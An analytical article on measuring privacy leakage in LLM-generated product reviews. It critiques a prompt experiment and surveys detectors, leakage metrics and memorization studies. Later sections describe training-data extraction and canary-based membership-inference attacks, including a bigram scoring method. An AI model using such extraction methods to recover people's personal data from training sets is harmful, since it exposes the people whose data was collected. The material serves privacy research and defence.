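The two prompted language models did best, especially on highly sensitive details, though newer models have since replaced both. Privacy Filter's score of 0.57 is partly misleading because much of it came from broad labels for account and identity numbers. Privacy Filter did poorly on details such as religion.

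The texts include social media and e-commerce, but Vats and colleagues don't report separate scores for those, so the table doesn't show how well any detector picks up a shopper's remark about her knees. They also warn that generated text may state illnesses and religions more plainly than people do, which is a bigger problem for scanning human reviews than synthetic ones.

Other tests give quite different scores. *PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) combined ten public datasets and tested eight published systems on them, all of which scored below 0.14. Presidio, the weakest detector in the table above, scored highest, but it found nothing for most of the 48 types of detail. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) measured an F1 of 0.587 for Privacy Filter on the small set of synthetic examples that comes with the model. Dates accounted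 for 44.5% of Privacy Filter's false alarms.

Some of the variation comes from the labels. Hsu and Berlin had a language model relabel two popular benchmarks using detailed written definitions. In one benchmark, 59–86% of the marked examples in five categories, such as passport and credit card numbers, were marked only under the original labels. One original label treated "YV9022888" as a passport number, though the sentence only told someone not to forget to bring it. Scoring against that label would penalize a detector for reasonably ignoring the code. Two other language models judged a sample of the disputed examples and agreed with the new labels about 70% of the time.

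Benchmarks also contain many more personal details than ordinary text. A detector can do well on a benchmark and still flag many harmless messages, so Hsu and Berlin set the sensitivity of each detector they compared by running it on 100,000 real conversations with chatbots. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 synthetic reviews mention an illness. A detector that finds 90 of those 100 reviews but also flags 2% of the other 9,900 produces 288 flags, of which 198 are wrong.

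### A language model as judge

A language model can look for anything the operator can describe in a prompt. *A False Sense of Privacy* (2025) includes a prompt for sorting the claims in a text into 16 sensitive categories, including age, health, mental health, pets, spouse, partner and relationship status. These categories suit product reviews much better than categories such as account numbers and passwords.

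*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) used a language model to search 44,588 social media posts by AI agents for details about the agents' owners. The model flagged 6,220 posts with high confidence and 3,381 with medium confidence. Two of the researchers then read samples and found that 12% of the high-confidence flags and 41% of the medium-confidence flags were wrong. They also found that the model had missed a disclosure in 1.7% of the 33,480 posts it had cleared.

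Hand checks like these make it possible to correct a count. The estimated number of posts with a real disclosure is

6,220 × 0.88 + 3,381 × 0.59 + 33,480 × 0.017 ≈ 8,000

The researchers counted only the high-confidence flags, which gives 6,220 and is probably too low. Counting every flag gives 9,601, which is too high. An operator can make the same correction for synthetic reviews, but should check a sample from each dataset because a detector's error rates may differ between human and generated text.

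The operator can also ask a model to rate how private a whole text is, without listing its details. Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, had 13 language models and 677 people rate texts from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely private). The 250 texts included 25 Trustpilot reviews and 25 Yelp reviews. People often disagreed with each other, scoring 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models scored 0.58 overall, but the smallest ones scored only 0.13 among themselves.

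The models' ratings were close to the average human rating but tended to be higher. People most often chose 1 or 2, while the models chose 3 or 4 more often than people did. A judge's score therefore means little by itself, but it is more useful for comparing two sets of reviews if the operator uses the same model and prompt for both.

### Counts and densities

Atwal and colleagues summarise the output of their tagger with two pairs of numbers. Let T be the number of words in a review, leaving out punctuation. If the tagger finds e named entities, the entity density is

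ρ = e / T

They also count nominal mentions, which are subjects, objects, proper nouns and pronouns, as a rough sign of personal narrative. If a review contains n different ones, the nominal density is

δ = n / T

They report the mean and maximum of each count and density across the whole dataset. The counts help identify long reviews in which many details accumulate, and the densities short ones in which a few words may reveal a lot.

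Four of their real examples show how the densities behave:

| Review | What it reveals | Entity density | Nominal density |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My granddaughter loves these!" | A grandchild | 0 | 0.750 |
| "Bought this in XL for my 11yo who is 5'8 and 110." | A child's age, height, weight and size | 0.250 | 0.417 |
| A baseball cap | The writer's university, degree and years in Hawaii | 0.086 | 0.293 |
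| Compression socks | A painful heel condition, a shoe size and a boyfriend | 0.025 | 0.284 |

The first review has four words. Three count as nominal mentions, presumably "My", "granddaughter" and "these", so its nominal density is 3/4, or 0.75. The second has twelve words, of which five count, so its density is 5/12, or about 0.417. Nominal density therefore ranks the first review higher, although it reveals much less.

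Entity density ranks these two reviews correctly. Three of the twelve words in the second review count as entities, a density of 0.25, while the first review has none. But the compression socks review, the only one of the four that mentions a medical condition, has an entity density almost as low as the first review's.

Nominal density doesn't reliably measure personal detail because it depends on grammar. "I" and "they" count as much as "granddaughter", and so does "these", which refers to the product. In the real Amazon reviews, about one word in four was a nominal mention. A rise in nominal density may mean that reviews have become more personal, or only that they contain more complete sentences.

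Length affects both densities and counts. If the customer had added the twelve words "It washes well and the colour has not faded at all yet", the review would reveal just as much about the child, but its entity density would fall from 0.25 to 0.125. The nominal count tends to rise with length because a longer review has more subjects and pronouns, even if the extra sentences are about a zip. When a new prompt makes synthetic reviews longer, the analyst should compare reviews of similar length or count specific details such as children and illnesses.

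Neither measure shows whether the generator copied a detail or invented it.

### Finding unusual writers

Someone with a distinctive way of writing may be recognisable even without naming anyone. Atwal and colleagues look for such people by turning each review into an embedding and averaging the embeddings of all the reviews by one user. Call the result u. For user i, in a dataset of N users, they first calculate the average similarity to everyone else:

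Sᵢ = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ cos(uᵢ, uⱼ), summed over all other users j

The cosine, cos, is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and lower when they differ. The researchers then express the result as a z-score, the number of standard deviations from the mean:

zᵢ = (Sᵢ − μ) / σ

Here μ is the mean of S across all users and σ is its standard deviation. If μ is 0.80 and σ is 0.05, a user with an average similarity of 0.60 has a z-score of −4, which is far below the mean.

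But hundreds of people may be far from the crowd together. Customers who review only fishing tackle might differ from everyone else and still resemble one another, which makes any one of them hard to pick out. The researchers therefore also measure the distance to the user's nearest neighbour:

dᵢ = the smallest value of 1 − cos(uᵢ, uⱼ) over all other users j

A user is a stylistic outlier if z is below one threshold and d is above another. For the real reviews, the researchers tried z thresholds from −2 to −5 and set the d threshold at 0.0001. They measure the dataset's risk by the number of outliers.

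The fishing example also suggests that a customer who reviews an unusual product in an ordinary style could count as a stylistic outlier. The researchers remove very common words such as "the", "is" and "at" before making the embeddings, and the remaining words are mostly about the product. In *Evaluating Synthetic Data Generation from User Generated Text*, Chim, Ive and Liakata separate meaning from style more carefully, using one set of scores for meaning and others for style, including one based on parts of speech.

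The test has a further problem when applied to synthetic reviews. Atwal and colleagues prompted the model to supply a user ID with each review, so the "users" in the output are invented. An outlier among them endangers a real person only if the writing resembles a real customer's, and checking this requires a comparison with the real reviews.

### Comparing the output with the source data

Some measures make that comparison for names and other private entities. In their work on court cases and clinical notes, Zhao and Field (2025), in *Controlled Generation for Private Synthetic Text*, define two. One is the percentage of generated texts that contain at least one private entity from the source data:

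PIPP = 100 × (texts with at least one private entity) / (all generated texts)

PIPP stands for "private information presence percentage". The other is the entity leakage percentage:

ELP = 100 × (private entities that appear in the output) / (all private entities in the source data)

When the source data are examples in a prompt, Zhao and Field check each output only against the examples in its own prompt, and average the ELP over all outputs. After fine-tuning, they check the output against the whole training set and count each entity once.

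The two percentages can move in opposite directions. Suppose a retailer's source data contain 200 private entities and its generator writes 1,000 reviews. If 40 reviews mention Millbrook and nothing else leaks, PIPP is 4% and ELP is 0.5%. If only 10 reviews leak anything, but each contains two entities that appear in no other review, PIPP is 1% and ELP is 10%. Similarly, in the court cases, fine-tuning with differential privacy had a PIPP of 1.56% and an ELP of 0.73%, while one of Zhao and Field's own methods had a PIPP of 3.94% and an ELP of 0.35%.

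ELP also depends on how much text the operator generates, because more reviews can add to the list of leaked entities but can't remove any. PIPP should stay roughly the same as the dataset grows.

Both percentages depend heavily on what counts as private. Ramesh, Smolyak and colleagues (2025) include ELP in *SynthTextEval*, a free toolkit for evaluating synthetic text. They tried it on the same collection of court cases and found that 48.5% of the personal entities reappeared after fine-tuning with differential privacy, while Zhao and Field got 0.73% with the same ε of 8. The experiments may differ in several ways, but Zhao and Field counted only direct identifiers, and a country or a year is much more likely to reappear than a full name. Counting only direct identifiers would also miss the daughter, her height and her illness in a product review.

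Both percentages also count coincidental matches. To make these less likely, SynthTextEval can look for the words around an entity as well:

context leakage = 100 × (entities that reappear with the k words around them) / (all such passages in the source data)

A match on "Millbrook" alone could be a coincidence, but a match on "no shop in Millbrook carries her length" is much less likely to be one. Matching word sequences still misses details that the generator has reworded. Chim and colleagues' measure has the same weakness because it scores a synthetic text as more private when it shares fewer word sequences with its source.

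SynthTextEval can also test a generator with canaries, which are artificial records planted in the training data. The toolkit ranks a canary against similar phrases by how likely the generator is to produce it. When Ramesh and colleagues planted an email address 100 times in clinical notes and fine-tuned without differential privacy, it ranked first. When they planted it once, it ranked 1,941st, no better than its rank of 1,003rd when they didn't plant it. The single-copy result is more relevant to reviews because most customers' details appear only once or twice. However, the researchers caution that canaries don't always reflect how much real information leaks.

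The toolkit has a viewer for cases that can't be settled with numbers. It shows a synthetic text beside the real texts closest to it in meaning, or beside those that mention the same name or place. A reader can then tell a harmless detail, such as a judge's name in a court case, from a harmful one, such as a patient's name in a clinical note.

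## The experiment that compared plain and demanding prompts

If realism brings personal details with it, a language model should include more of them when the prompt demands realistic reviews than when it doesn't. Atwal and colleagues made that comparison in 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while looking for prompts that would produce more varied reviews. They reported that the more demanding prompts led to more mentions of family members, body measurements and clothing sizes. But their published averages support a narrower conclusion, that the most detailed fixed prompt made the reviews longer, and longer reviews contain more names and pronouns.

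### The three prompts

The plain prompt (level 1) contains several example reviews, each with a star rating and a user ID, and instructions to write a certain number of new reviews in the same format. The new reviews should suit a variety of products, keep the style and tone of the examples, and have a similar spread of ratings. The model must not copy details or phrases from the examples.

The fashion prompt, level 2, keeps most of this wording, including the ban on copying, but the examples and the requested reviews are all about fashion and clothing. It also adds demands that the sentiment be typical of each star rating, that the vocabulary vary, and that every review describe a unique experience or aspect of a product. The model must also avoid reviews that seem generic or unlike ordinary customer feedback.

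Neither prompt includes instructions to write longer reviews or to mention relatives or measurements. But a model that has to describe a unique experience every time needs more words than one that can write "Great quality". Relatives are also an easy way to make an experience unique, because the model can vary who the black socks were bought for when there is little left to say about the socks themselves.

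The third prompt, level 3, is adaptive, meaning a program rewrites it during the experiment. The published results for this prompt come only from GPT-4o.

### How the adaptive prompt changes

The program works in a loop:

1. It sends the model a base prompt that asks for realistic and varied product reviews.
2. The model writes a batch of reviews.
3. The program runs six checks on the batch.
4. For each check that the batch fails, the program takes an instruction from a list written for that check and adds it to the next prompt, under a heading such as "length diversity guidelines".
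5. The model writes another batch using the longer prompt, and the program checks it again.

Each heading can have up to three instructions. Before adding a fourth, the program removes the oldest, so the prompt never contains more than 18 of these instructions. The researchers set this limit because a model may stop following important instructions when a prompt has too many.

One check measures whether the reviews use varied words, and another measures whether they differ from one another in meaning. A third compares the sentiment with the star ratings. The program also looks for anomalous reviews and for duplicates of earlier ones. The last check is on length: 25% of the reviews should have 1–10 words, 40% should have 11–40, 25% should have 41–80, and 10% should have more than 80.

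None of the six checks looks for mentions of a family member, an illness or a body measurement. The researchers had already built measures of names and pronouns to assess privacy but didn't use them in the loop. The check for anomalous reviews comes closest, since an unusual review could point to an unusual person. But an ordinary review such as "My granddaughter loves these!" would probably pass.

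The check on meaning may even encourage personal details, because it is meant to make the model describe unique contexts and experiences. A batch that mentions a niece's graduation and a father's knee operation could pass when one with only bland remarks about quality might fail. The program also keeps every batch, even those that fail, so a seventh check, for personal details, would have affected only later reviews.

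### The reported rise in personal details

Atwal and colleagues found that the plain prompt produced short, fragmentary reviews that rarely contained sensitive terms. The fashion prompt produced longer, more expressive reviews, in which the researchers noticed more pronouns and sensitive terms, especially references to relatives, heights, weights and clothing sizes.

The researchers judged the adaptive prompt's reviews to be the most realistic, with a natural mixture of brief comments and longer stories. They also reported a notable rise in sensitive content, again mostly about family. They don't say whether the rise was compared with the plain prompt or the fashion prompt, and they give no count of relatives or measurements for any of the three prompts.

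Their main example begins with the review "Purchased this bowtie for my daughter". The synthetic version reads "Bought this beanie for my daughter and she hasn't taken it off since". The model changed the garment and added a short story about how much the daughter likes it. The researchers describe the new version as richer and more personal, and write that it introduces kinship and emotional connection, but the first review already mentioned the daughter.

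The researchers call the bowtie review "the original" without explaining where it came from. It was presumably one of the examples in the prompt. If so, the model kept the customer's phrase "for my daughter" despite the ban on copying. That phrase is too common to identify anyone, but similar copying would be more dangerous with the real review of an extra-large garment for a tall eleven-year-old, if the model changed the garment but kept the child's measurements. If the model had instead written the bowtie review earlier, it was already mentioning daughters before the researchers demanded more realism.

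One pair of reviews can't show that a prompt made personal details more common. The only relevant published numbers are averages from the tagging software.

### What the averages show

The table gives the averages for nominal mentions (mostly nouns and pronouns) and named entities in each set of synthetic reviews and in the 2.5 million real ones. The last column is an estimate, made by dividing the nominal count by the nominal density.

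| Reviews | Nominal count | Nominal density | Entity count | Entity density | Approximate words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, plain prompt | 2.62 | 0.215 | 0.20 | 0.018 | 12 |
| Claude, fashion prompt | 5.89 | 0.230 | 0.53 | 0.021 | 26 |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 1.65 | 0.185 | 0.16 | 0.019 | 9 |
| GPT-4o, fashion prompt | 3.82 | 0.229 | 0.27 | 0.017 | 17 |
| GPT-4o, adaptive prompt | 2.45 | 0.206 | 0.26 | 0.027 | 12 |
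| Real reviews | 7.64 | 0.257 | 0.71 | 0.027 | 30 |

The nominal count more than doubled for both models when the fashion prompt replaced the plain one, but the density rose only slightly for Claude and by about a quarter for GPT-4o. Claude's count rose from 2.62 to 5.89. Longer reviews with the same density would have raised it to about 5.5, so length accounts for roughly nine-tenths of the increase. Length accounts for about two-thirds of GPT-4o's increase from 1.65 to 3.82, since it alone would have raised the count to about 3.1.

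These lengths are approximate, because dividing one average by another gives too low a figure when long reviews are less dense than short ones. But they fit the examples the researchers quote. One of Claude's reviews from the plain prompt is a nine-word complaint that a product is garbage and broke within a day, and one from the fashion prompt is 28 words of praise for a pair of jeans. Dividing the entity counts by the entity densities gives similar lengths, between 9 and 26 words.

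The density figures may understate how personal the longer reviews became. The researchers count each nominal word only once per review, so four uses of "my" count as one. Long reviews repeat such words more often, which lowers their measured density. If density stays level while reviews double in length, personal language per word may therefore have increased somewhat.

The averages are also too coarse to show the change the researchers describe. Suppose a new prompt raises the share of reviews with the phrase "my daughter" from 1% to 5%. That would be a large increase in family references, but it would add at most about 0.08 to the average nominal count, since the phrase contains two nominal words. A rise that small would be hard to notice beside the changes of 2 or 3 in the table. The researchers may well have seen more mentions of daughters when they read the reviews, but these averages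 can't confirm that or rule it out.

Length could be the whole explanation for the extra personal details, since longer reviews have more room for them. In that case, the operator could remove many of them by asking for shorter reviews. But if the demand for realism itself produces the details, short reviews would contain them too.

### The adaptive prompt's results

The adaptive prompt's averages are harder to reconcile with the researchers' account. With GPT-4o, the nominal count fell from 3.82 under the fashion prompt to 2.45 under the adaptive one, and the nominal density also fell. Both were still a rise from the plain prompt, and references to relatives could have increased while other nominal words became rarer. But the table shows no general rise in personal language from the fashion prompt to the adaptive one.

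Entity density rose from 0.017 to 0.027, about the level found in real reviews. But the number of entities per review hardly changed, so the rise probably comes from shorter reviews. Some of it may also come from tagging errors, which are common in the very short reviews that the length check requires.

The table implies an average review length of about 12 words. Reviews that met the length targets would average at least 23, even if each were as short as its band allowed. The estimate of 12 could be somewhat too low, but the true average could be 23 only if the longer reviews contained very few nouns and pronouns that count as nominal mentions. The model may have missed its targets, or the average may include early batches that failed the length check, since the program never discards any batches.

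By nominal count, the adaptive reviews are also less like real reviews than the fashion reviews are. The researchers judged the adaptive reviews the most realistic, but they seem to have based this on reading them, because they report no test in which readers or software tried to tell the synthetic reviews from real ones.

Atwal and colleagues don't report how many synthetic reviews they generated. Claude's average counts are all exact to three decimal places, as they would be if each set contained 1,000 reviews. In sets of that size, the rise in the nominal count from the plain prompt to the fashion prompt is much too large to be chance. But reviews that a model writes in the same batch can influence one another, so 1,000 of them provide less evidence than 1,000 independent reviews. The researchers also report only one set for each combination of model and prompt. Slightly different wording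 of the same demands might have produced quite different numbers.

### Clothing as a rival explanation

The fashion prompt changed the subject as well as the demands. A reviewer's height, weight and size are relevant to a review of clothes but not to a review of a phone charger. In Claude's review of the jeans, the reviewer says the length is right for their height. A plain request for a review of jeans might have produced the same remark.

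With invented numbers, suppose that reviews give the writer's size or height at these rates:

| | Plain wording | Demanding wording |
|---|---|---|
| Any product | 2% | 3% |
| Clothing | 20% | 24% |

An experiment that compared plain prompts for reviews of any product with demanding prompts for reviews of clothing would find a rise from 2% to 24%. In this example, the demand for realism adds only 1 percentage point for products in general and 4 for clothing, so most of the rise comes from the switch to clothing. Atwal and colleagues tested only two of the four combinations of prompt and product, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the demand from the effect of the product.

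The change of subject could also explain some of the family references, since people often buy clothes for their children and grandchildren. The greater length seems more likely to come from the demand for unique experiences, although clothing reviews may also be longer because they have to cover fit and fabric.

Another result also suggests that the subject mattered. To measure variety, the researchers linked similar reviews into a network and calculated the average distance along its links. The fashion prompt demanded reviews that differed from one another in meaning, yet the average distance fell by more than half for both models. The researchers present this as a trade-off in which reviews became longer but closer in meaning. A simpler explanation is that reviews of dresses and jeans resemble one another more than reviews of dresses and blenders do.

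The real reviews may all have been about fashion too. Atwal and colleagues don't name a product category, but their 2.5 million reviews match the size of only the fashion category in the set of Amazon reviews that McAuley Lab collected in 2023. The reviews they quote are also of fashion items: a baseball cap, compression socks and an extra-large garment. If all the real reviews were about fashion, the fashion prompt brought the synthetic reviews closer to them partly by asking for reviews of the same kind of product.

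It is unclear whether the adaptive prompt was limited to clothing. The researchers describe its base prompt only as a request for realistic and varied product reviews. If the reviews again covered other products, that could help explain why the nominal count fell.

### Distances between invented customers

Atwal and colleagues also applied their test for customers with distinctive writing. With the adaptive prompt, the least typical customers were further from their nearest neighbours, and the researchers concluded that the risk of identification had increased.

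By the same measure, however, the fashion prompt had reduced the risk, even though the other privacy measure had risen. A table in the paper's appendix gives a nearest-neighbour distance for each dataset, apparently the cutoff for the most isolated 1% of customers. Under the fashion prompt, this distance fell from 0.00015 to 0.00003 for Claude and from 0.00029 to 0.00006 for GPT-4o. The adaptive prompt then raised it to 0.0064, about a hundred times as high as under the fashion prompt. The distance for real reviews was 0.18.

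Comparisons like these are unreliable because the researchers trained a new embedding model on each dataset. Such a model learns what words mean from the words around them. The researchers did this to keep outside text from influencing the results, which is reasonable when studying a single dataset. But each model arranges words differently, so a distance of 0.001 may not mean the same thing in two models.

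The amount of training text makes this worse. If each synthetic set had about 1,000 reviews, its model was trained on perhaps 9,000 to 26,000 words, while the model for the real reviews was trained on tens of millions. A model trained on so little text may barely separate the words, which would place all the reviews close together. The gap between 0.00003 and 0.18 may therefore reflect the size of the datasets more than the writing. Using the same embedding model for every dataset, pretrained on other text and left unchanged, would avoid this problem.

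The researchers also used a lower threshold for the adaptive reviews. For real customers, they looked at people who were at least two to five standard deviations less similar to everyone else than the average customer was. For the adaptive reviews, the threshold was only one. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 16% of customers would fall beyond that threshold in any dataset, even if nobody's writing was unusual. The researchers had proposed measuring risk by the number of stylistic outliers, but they don't report that number for the synthetic sets.

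Even perfect distances would be little help in judging the danger to real people, because the model made up the customers along with the reviews. The word "style" may also be too strong for the real dataset. If the reviews came from the fashion category, which had 2.5 million reviews by about 2 million customers, most customers probably wrote only one. What the researchers treat as a customer's style would be little more than the contents of a single review.

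### Privacy in the abstract and in the results

In the abstract, Atwal and colleagues say their method makes synthetic reviews more varied "while preserving reviewer privacy". In the conclusion, they describe the output as privacy-preserving data that could be used to fine-tune other companies' models and help eBay understand its customers. But in the body of the paper, they report that the adaptive prompt produced more realistic reviews with greater privacy risks.

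Both descriptions could be partly right, because they may involve different comparisons. All the synthetic sets have fewer nominal mentions and entities per review than the real reviews. A company might therefore reveal less by sharing synthetic reviews instead of real ones. But the method that the researchers recommend seems to have made the output more personal than the plain prompt did.

Neither comparison shows that the method preserves privacy, because the researchers don't report checking whether details from the example reviews reappeared in the output. The ban on copying is only an instruction, and the bowtie example suggests that the model didn't always follow it.

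### Other comparisons of human and generated text

No one seems to have published a replication with 2026 models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are now several generations old, and a newer model might respond differently to the same prompts, for instance by following the ban on copying more closely or writing livelier reviews without being asked. A later paper from Santa Clara, *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Large Language Model Fine-Tuning for Privacy-Preserving Text Rewriting*, addresses recognisable style, but it trains a model to rewrite text and doesn't repeat the comparison of prompts.

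Other researchers have compared human and generated reviews, but mostly to see whether people or software could tell them apart. In an early study, *ChatGPT or Human?*, Mitrović, Andreoletti and Ayoub (2023) found that ChatGPT's restaurant reviews used no personal pronouns and expressed no feelings unless the prompt asked for them, which supports the idea that plain prompts give impersonal results. The generated reviews discussed food, service and atmosphere in much less specific detail than the human ones. Software had more trouble detecting reviews that ChatGPT had rephrased from human ones. The study used one of the first versions of ChatGPT, so the finding is mainly useful as history.

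Meng and colleagues demanded realism in their prompt, including memories and nostalgia, but their result is less alarming than that of Atwal and colleagues. The generated reviews had no more first-person pronouns per word than the real ones. They also had fewer past-tense verbs, about 3.4 per hundred words compared with 5.6 in the real reviews. People usually use past-tense verbs to tell stories about what happened to them. The model worked from product information, and the published prompt contains no customer reviews it could have copied. The study had only 25 reviews of each kind and none from a plain prompt, so it can't show what the demand for realism changed.

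Ziv, Unger and Geva (2026), in *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems*, kept the hotels and ratings the same and varied the information given to the model. They had GPT-4o-mini improve a large set of TripAdvisor reviews, as a customer might ask it to improve a draft. They also had it write new reviews of the same stays using only the ratings, the dates and facts about the hotel. They compared the reviews' variety, emotion and sentiment, but not their personal details.

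Their vocabulary counts still give some indication of how much personal detail the reviews contain. The human reviews contained 193,493 different words, the improved drafts 103,269, and the reviews written without a draft only 18,299, even though these were slightly longer on average than the human ones. The names of people, illnesses and small towns are mostly rare words, so a model with such a small vocabulary probably mentions fewer of them. The improved drafts kept far more of the variety, and presumably more of what customers had said about themselves. However, spelling mistakes also count as different words, so a model that corrects them reduces the vocabulary without removing anything private.

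The most detailed comparison of personal content concerns conversations about mental health. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play a person seeking help, using a profile drawn from a US health survey, while GPT-5.4 played the chatbot. GPT-5.4 then read the 240 transcripts and tried to infer 21 facts about each person, such as age, occupation and how depressed they were. It did the same with transcripts of real counselling sessions.

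The totals were almost identical, with an average of 9.03 facts from a synthetic conversation and 9.11 from a real one, but the kinds of facts differed. GPT-5.4 could infer how depressed the person was in 86% of the synthetic conversations and 27% of the real ones. For the person's sex, the figures were 25% and 86%, and for age, 47% and 88%. Seventeen of the 21 differences were statistically significant. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model told to play a distressed patient writes mostly about symptoms, while real people also reveal ordinary facts about themselves.

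Similarly, a review generator might match the overall amount of personal detail in real reviews but mention daughters too often and home towns too rarely. The averages that Atwal and colleagues published would not show this, because those averages combine all types of personal detail.

The longer conversations revealed more facts, but length explained only about 4% of the variation in the synthetic conversations and 6% in the real ones. In a longer text, the writer may only say more about facts already revealed, such as a bad knee. Length may therefore explain most of the rise in nominal mentions but not a rise in the number of different things that reviewers disclose.

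### What a cleaner test would hold fixed

A cleaner experiment would change only the demand for realism and keep the same model, settings, example reviews, products and mix of star ratings. The researcher could also study the effect of subject matter by running both wordings on clothing and on products in general, which would fill in all four cells of the table above.

A demand for realism may make reviews longer, and longer reviews have room to mention more relatives. In that case, the demand still caused the extra mentions, and forcing all the reviews to be the same length would hide that effect. The researcher should therefore report the number of details per review when the model chooses the length, and then compare reviews of equal length to see whether the demand also has an effect apart from length.

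The researcher should count mentions of relatives, measurements, sizes, illnesses and places separately. Someone who doesn't know which prompt produced which review should check a sample from each set by hand. It would also help to have readers try to tell the generated reviews from real ones, because otherwise the researcher can't be sure that the demanding prompt made its reviews more realistic.

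Another useful variation is to leave out the example reviews. If the model still mentions as many daughters, they probably don't come from the examples. If the number falls sharply, the model may be copying individual customers, or it may have learned from the examples only that reviewers talk about their families.

The experiment would be affordable. About 430 reviews per prompt would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in the share of reviews that mention a relative, at the usual significance level. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% would take about 3,800 per prompt. The researcher would need somewhat more if reviews from the same batch resemble one another. The researcher should also repeat the test with several wordings of each prompt.

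Some of the material already exists. For *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace* (2026), Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach used six language models to generate 78,724 reviews of businesses and services. They summarized human reviews from Google in one or two sentences each, then asked a model to write a review of 100 to 300 words from each summary. For about a third of the collection, they then made two more requests to make the text more human, including one for "personal" and "more emotive" writing.

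Schäfer and colleagues compared 200 linguistic features of the human and generated reviews. The ten largest differences all concerned vocabulary and punctuation. The researchers didn't count personal details, but they published identifiers that can be used to find each human original. Reviews that went through the extra requests can therefore be compared with those that didn't, and both with what customers wrote. The comparison is imperfect because each generated review began from a different summary and the groups differ somewhat in length. But each group has about 27,000 reviews, enough to detect even a small change in how often they mention a relative or an illness.

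## Searches for text copied from real people

To find out whether any daughter mentioned in a set of synthetic reviews is real, researchers have to compare the reviews with text written by people. Some give a model ordinary prompts and search its answers for passages that also appear on the web or in its training data. Others plant artificial records in the source data and look for traces of them in the output.

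### Overlap with the web

*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) studied how often chatbots repeat existing text when nobody is trying to make them do so. The researchers gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google 3,696 ordinary prompts, such as requests for a travel blog post or a satire about bad coffee. None of the models came with a list of its training data, so the researchers instead searched 10 terabytes of public web text from before April 2022. They counted a string as a match if it had at least 50 characters (about ten words) and appeared verbatim in the web text. On average, these matches made up 8–15% of the models' output.

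Those models are now several generations old, and many of the matches were harmless, such as the stock phrase "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". To measure how much memorization contributed, the researchers requested news articles about events from before and after the end of each model's training. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events, so the models were partly reproducing training text, but much of the overlap would have occurred without memorization. Only about 2.5% of the texts contained a matching string of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000.

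For one task, the researchers took IMDb's top 250 films, left out eight that were too recent for some of the models, and had each model write three reviews per film: one positive, one negative and one with no set opinion. They compared these with 4,388 human reviews that users posted after the models' training ended. At least half of the human reviews contained no matching string, while the typical generated review contained some.

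The average overlap for the human reviews was more than 7%, which made film reviews an exception to the general finding that models repeat more than people do. Aerni and colleagues attribute this to plagiarism. Of the 135 human reviews that overlapped with the web text by at least 80%, they found that 101 were copies of older IMDb reviews and 21 were copies from other sites. But these 135 reviews are only 3% of the human reviews, so if every review counts equally, they add at most about 3 percentage points to the average. The rest must come from reviews with less overlap, perhaps because their writers copied a few sentences or used stock phrases.

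A search for 50-character strings can easily miss a personal detail. The Amazon review "Bought this in XL for my 11yo who is 5'8 and 110." is 49 characters long, so a generator could reprint all of it without producing a match. Most matching strings contain nothing personal. The overlap rate is therefore a poor measure of privacy, although it shows that models repeat text without being prompted to.

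Aerni and colleagues also tried telling the models not to reproduce existing text. This cut the average overlap from about 16% to about 6% for Meta's Llama 3.1 models, and by at least 3 percentage points for the GPT and Claude models. But the models still occasionally reproduced strings of 600 to 700 characters. Atwal and colleagues banned copying in the prompts for their synthetic reviews, which may also have reduced copying without eliminating it.

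### Searches of complete training data

Some developers now publish everything they trained a model on, so researchers no longer need to use the web as a stand-in. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) searched the full training data of three such models for matches of at least 50 tokens (words or word fragments). Fifty tokens is roughly 150 to 200 characters, several times the minimum that Aerni and colleagues used.

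| What the model received | Outputs with a long match |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A new sentence similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% |

The ranges cover four pairs of a model and a training dataset. An attacker who already has the beginning of a document gets far more copied text than someone who types an ordinary sentence. But a model given no prompt can copy even more. Its output is then mostly licences, computer code and templates, which appear many times in the training data.

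A customer's review usually appears only once, so the matches with unrepeated text are more relevant here. When Barmina and colleagues counted only passages that occur once in the training data, one model still produced a long match in 6.6% of its outputs with no prompt and 5.1% in the attack. Repetition makes copying more likely, but models can also copy text that appears only once. The researchers tested only base models, which haven't had the further training that turns a model into an assistant, and they warn against applying the results to assistants.

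Two other recent searches also found little copying under ordinary conditions. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) had models fill gaps in existing texts, and only 1,624 of 1,279,880 answers (0.13%) came close to the original wording. *Mimir* (2026) presents a small model and checks its output for text copied from its training data. The model's responses to 1,000 ordinary prompts in English and Danish had only two matches of 50 tokens or more in about 141 million training documents.

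Even an exact match doesn't prove copying. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes earlier work by Liu and others in which models completed, word for word, passages that had never appeared in that exact form in their training data. This can happen when a passage is predictable or when the model has seen many near-copies of it. In a review, a sentence like "I bought these for my daughter and she loves them" is very predictable.

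### Planted film reviews

A retailer that has fine-tuned a generator on its customers' reviews can't learn much from these searches, which look for text from a model's original training. A better test controls which records the generator sees. *The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025) did this by planting canaries, or test records, in three public datasets, one of which contains 43,296 excerpts from film reviews. For each dataset, the researchers prepared 1,000 canaries and added about half of them, with at least a dozen copies of each. They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, on the data and had it write as many synthetic texts as there were real ones. An attacker with only the synthetic texts then had to work out which canaries the researchers had planted.

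The more successful of their attacks relies on pairs of neighbouring words. The attacker counts the pairs in the synthetic text and uses the counts to estimate how likely each word of the canary is to follow the one before:

P(wⱼ | wⱼ₋₁) = (C(wⱼ₋₁, wⱼ) + 1) / (C(wⱼ₋₁) + V)

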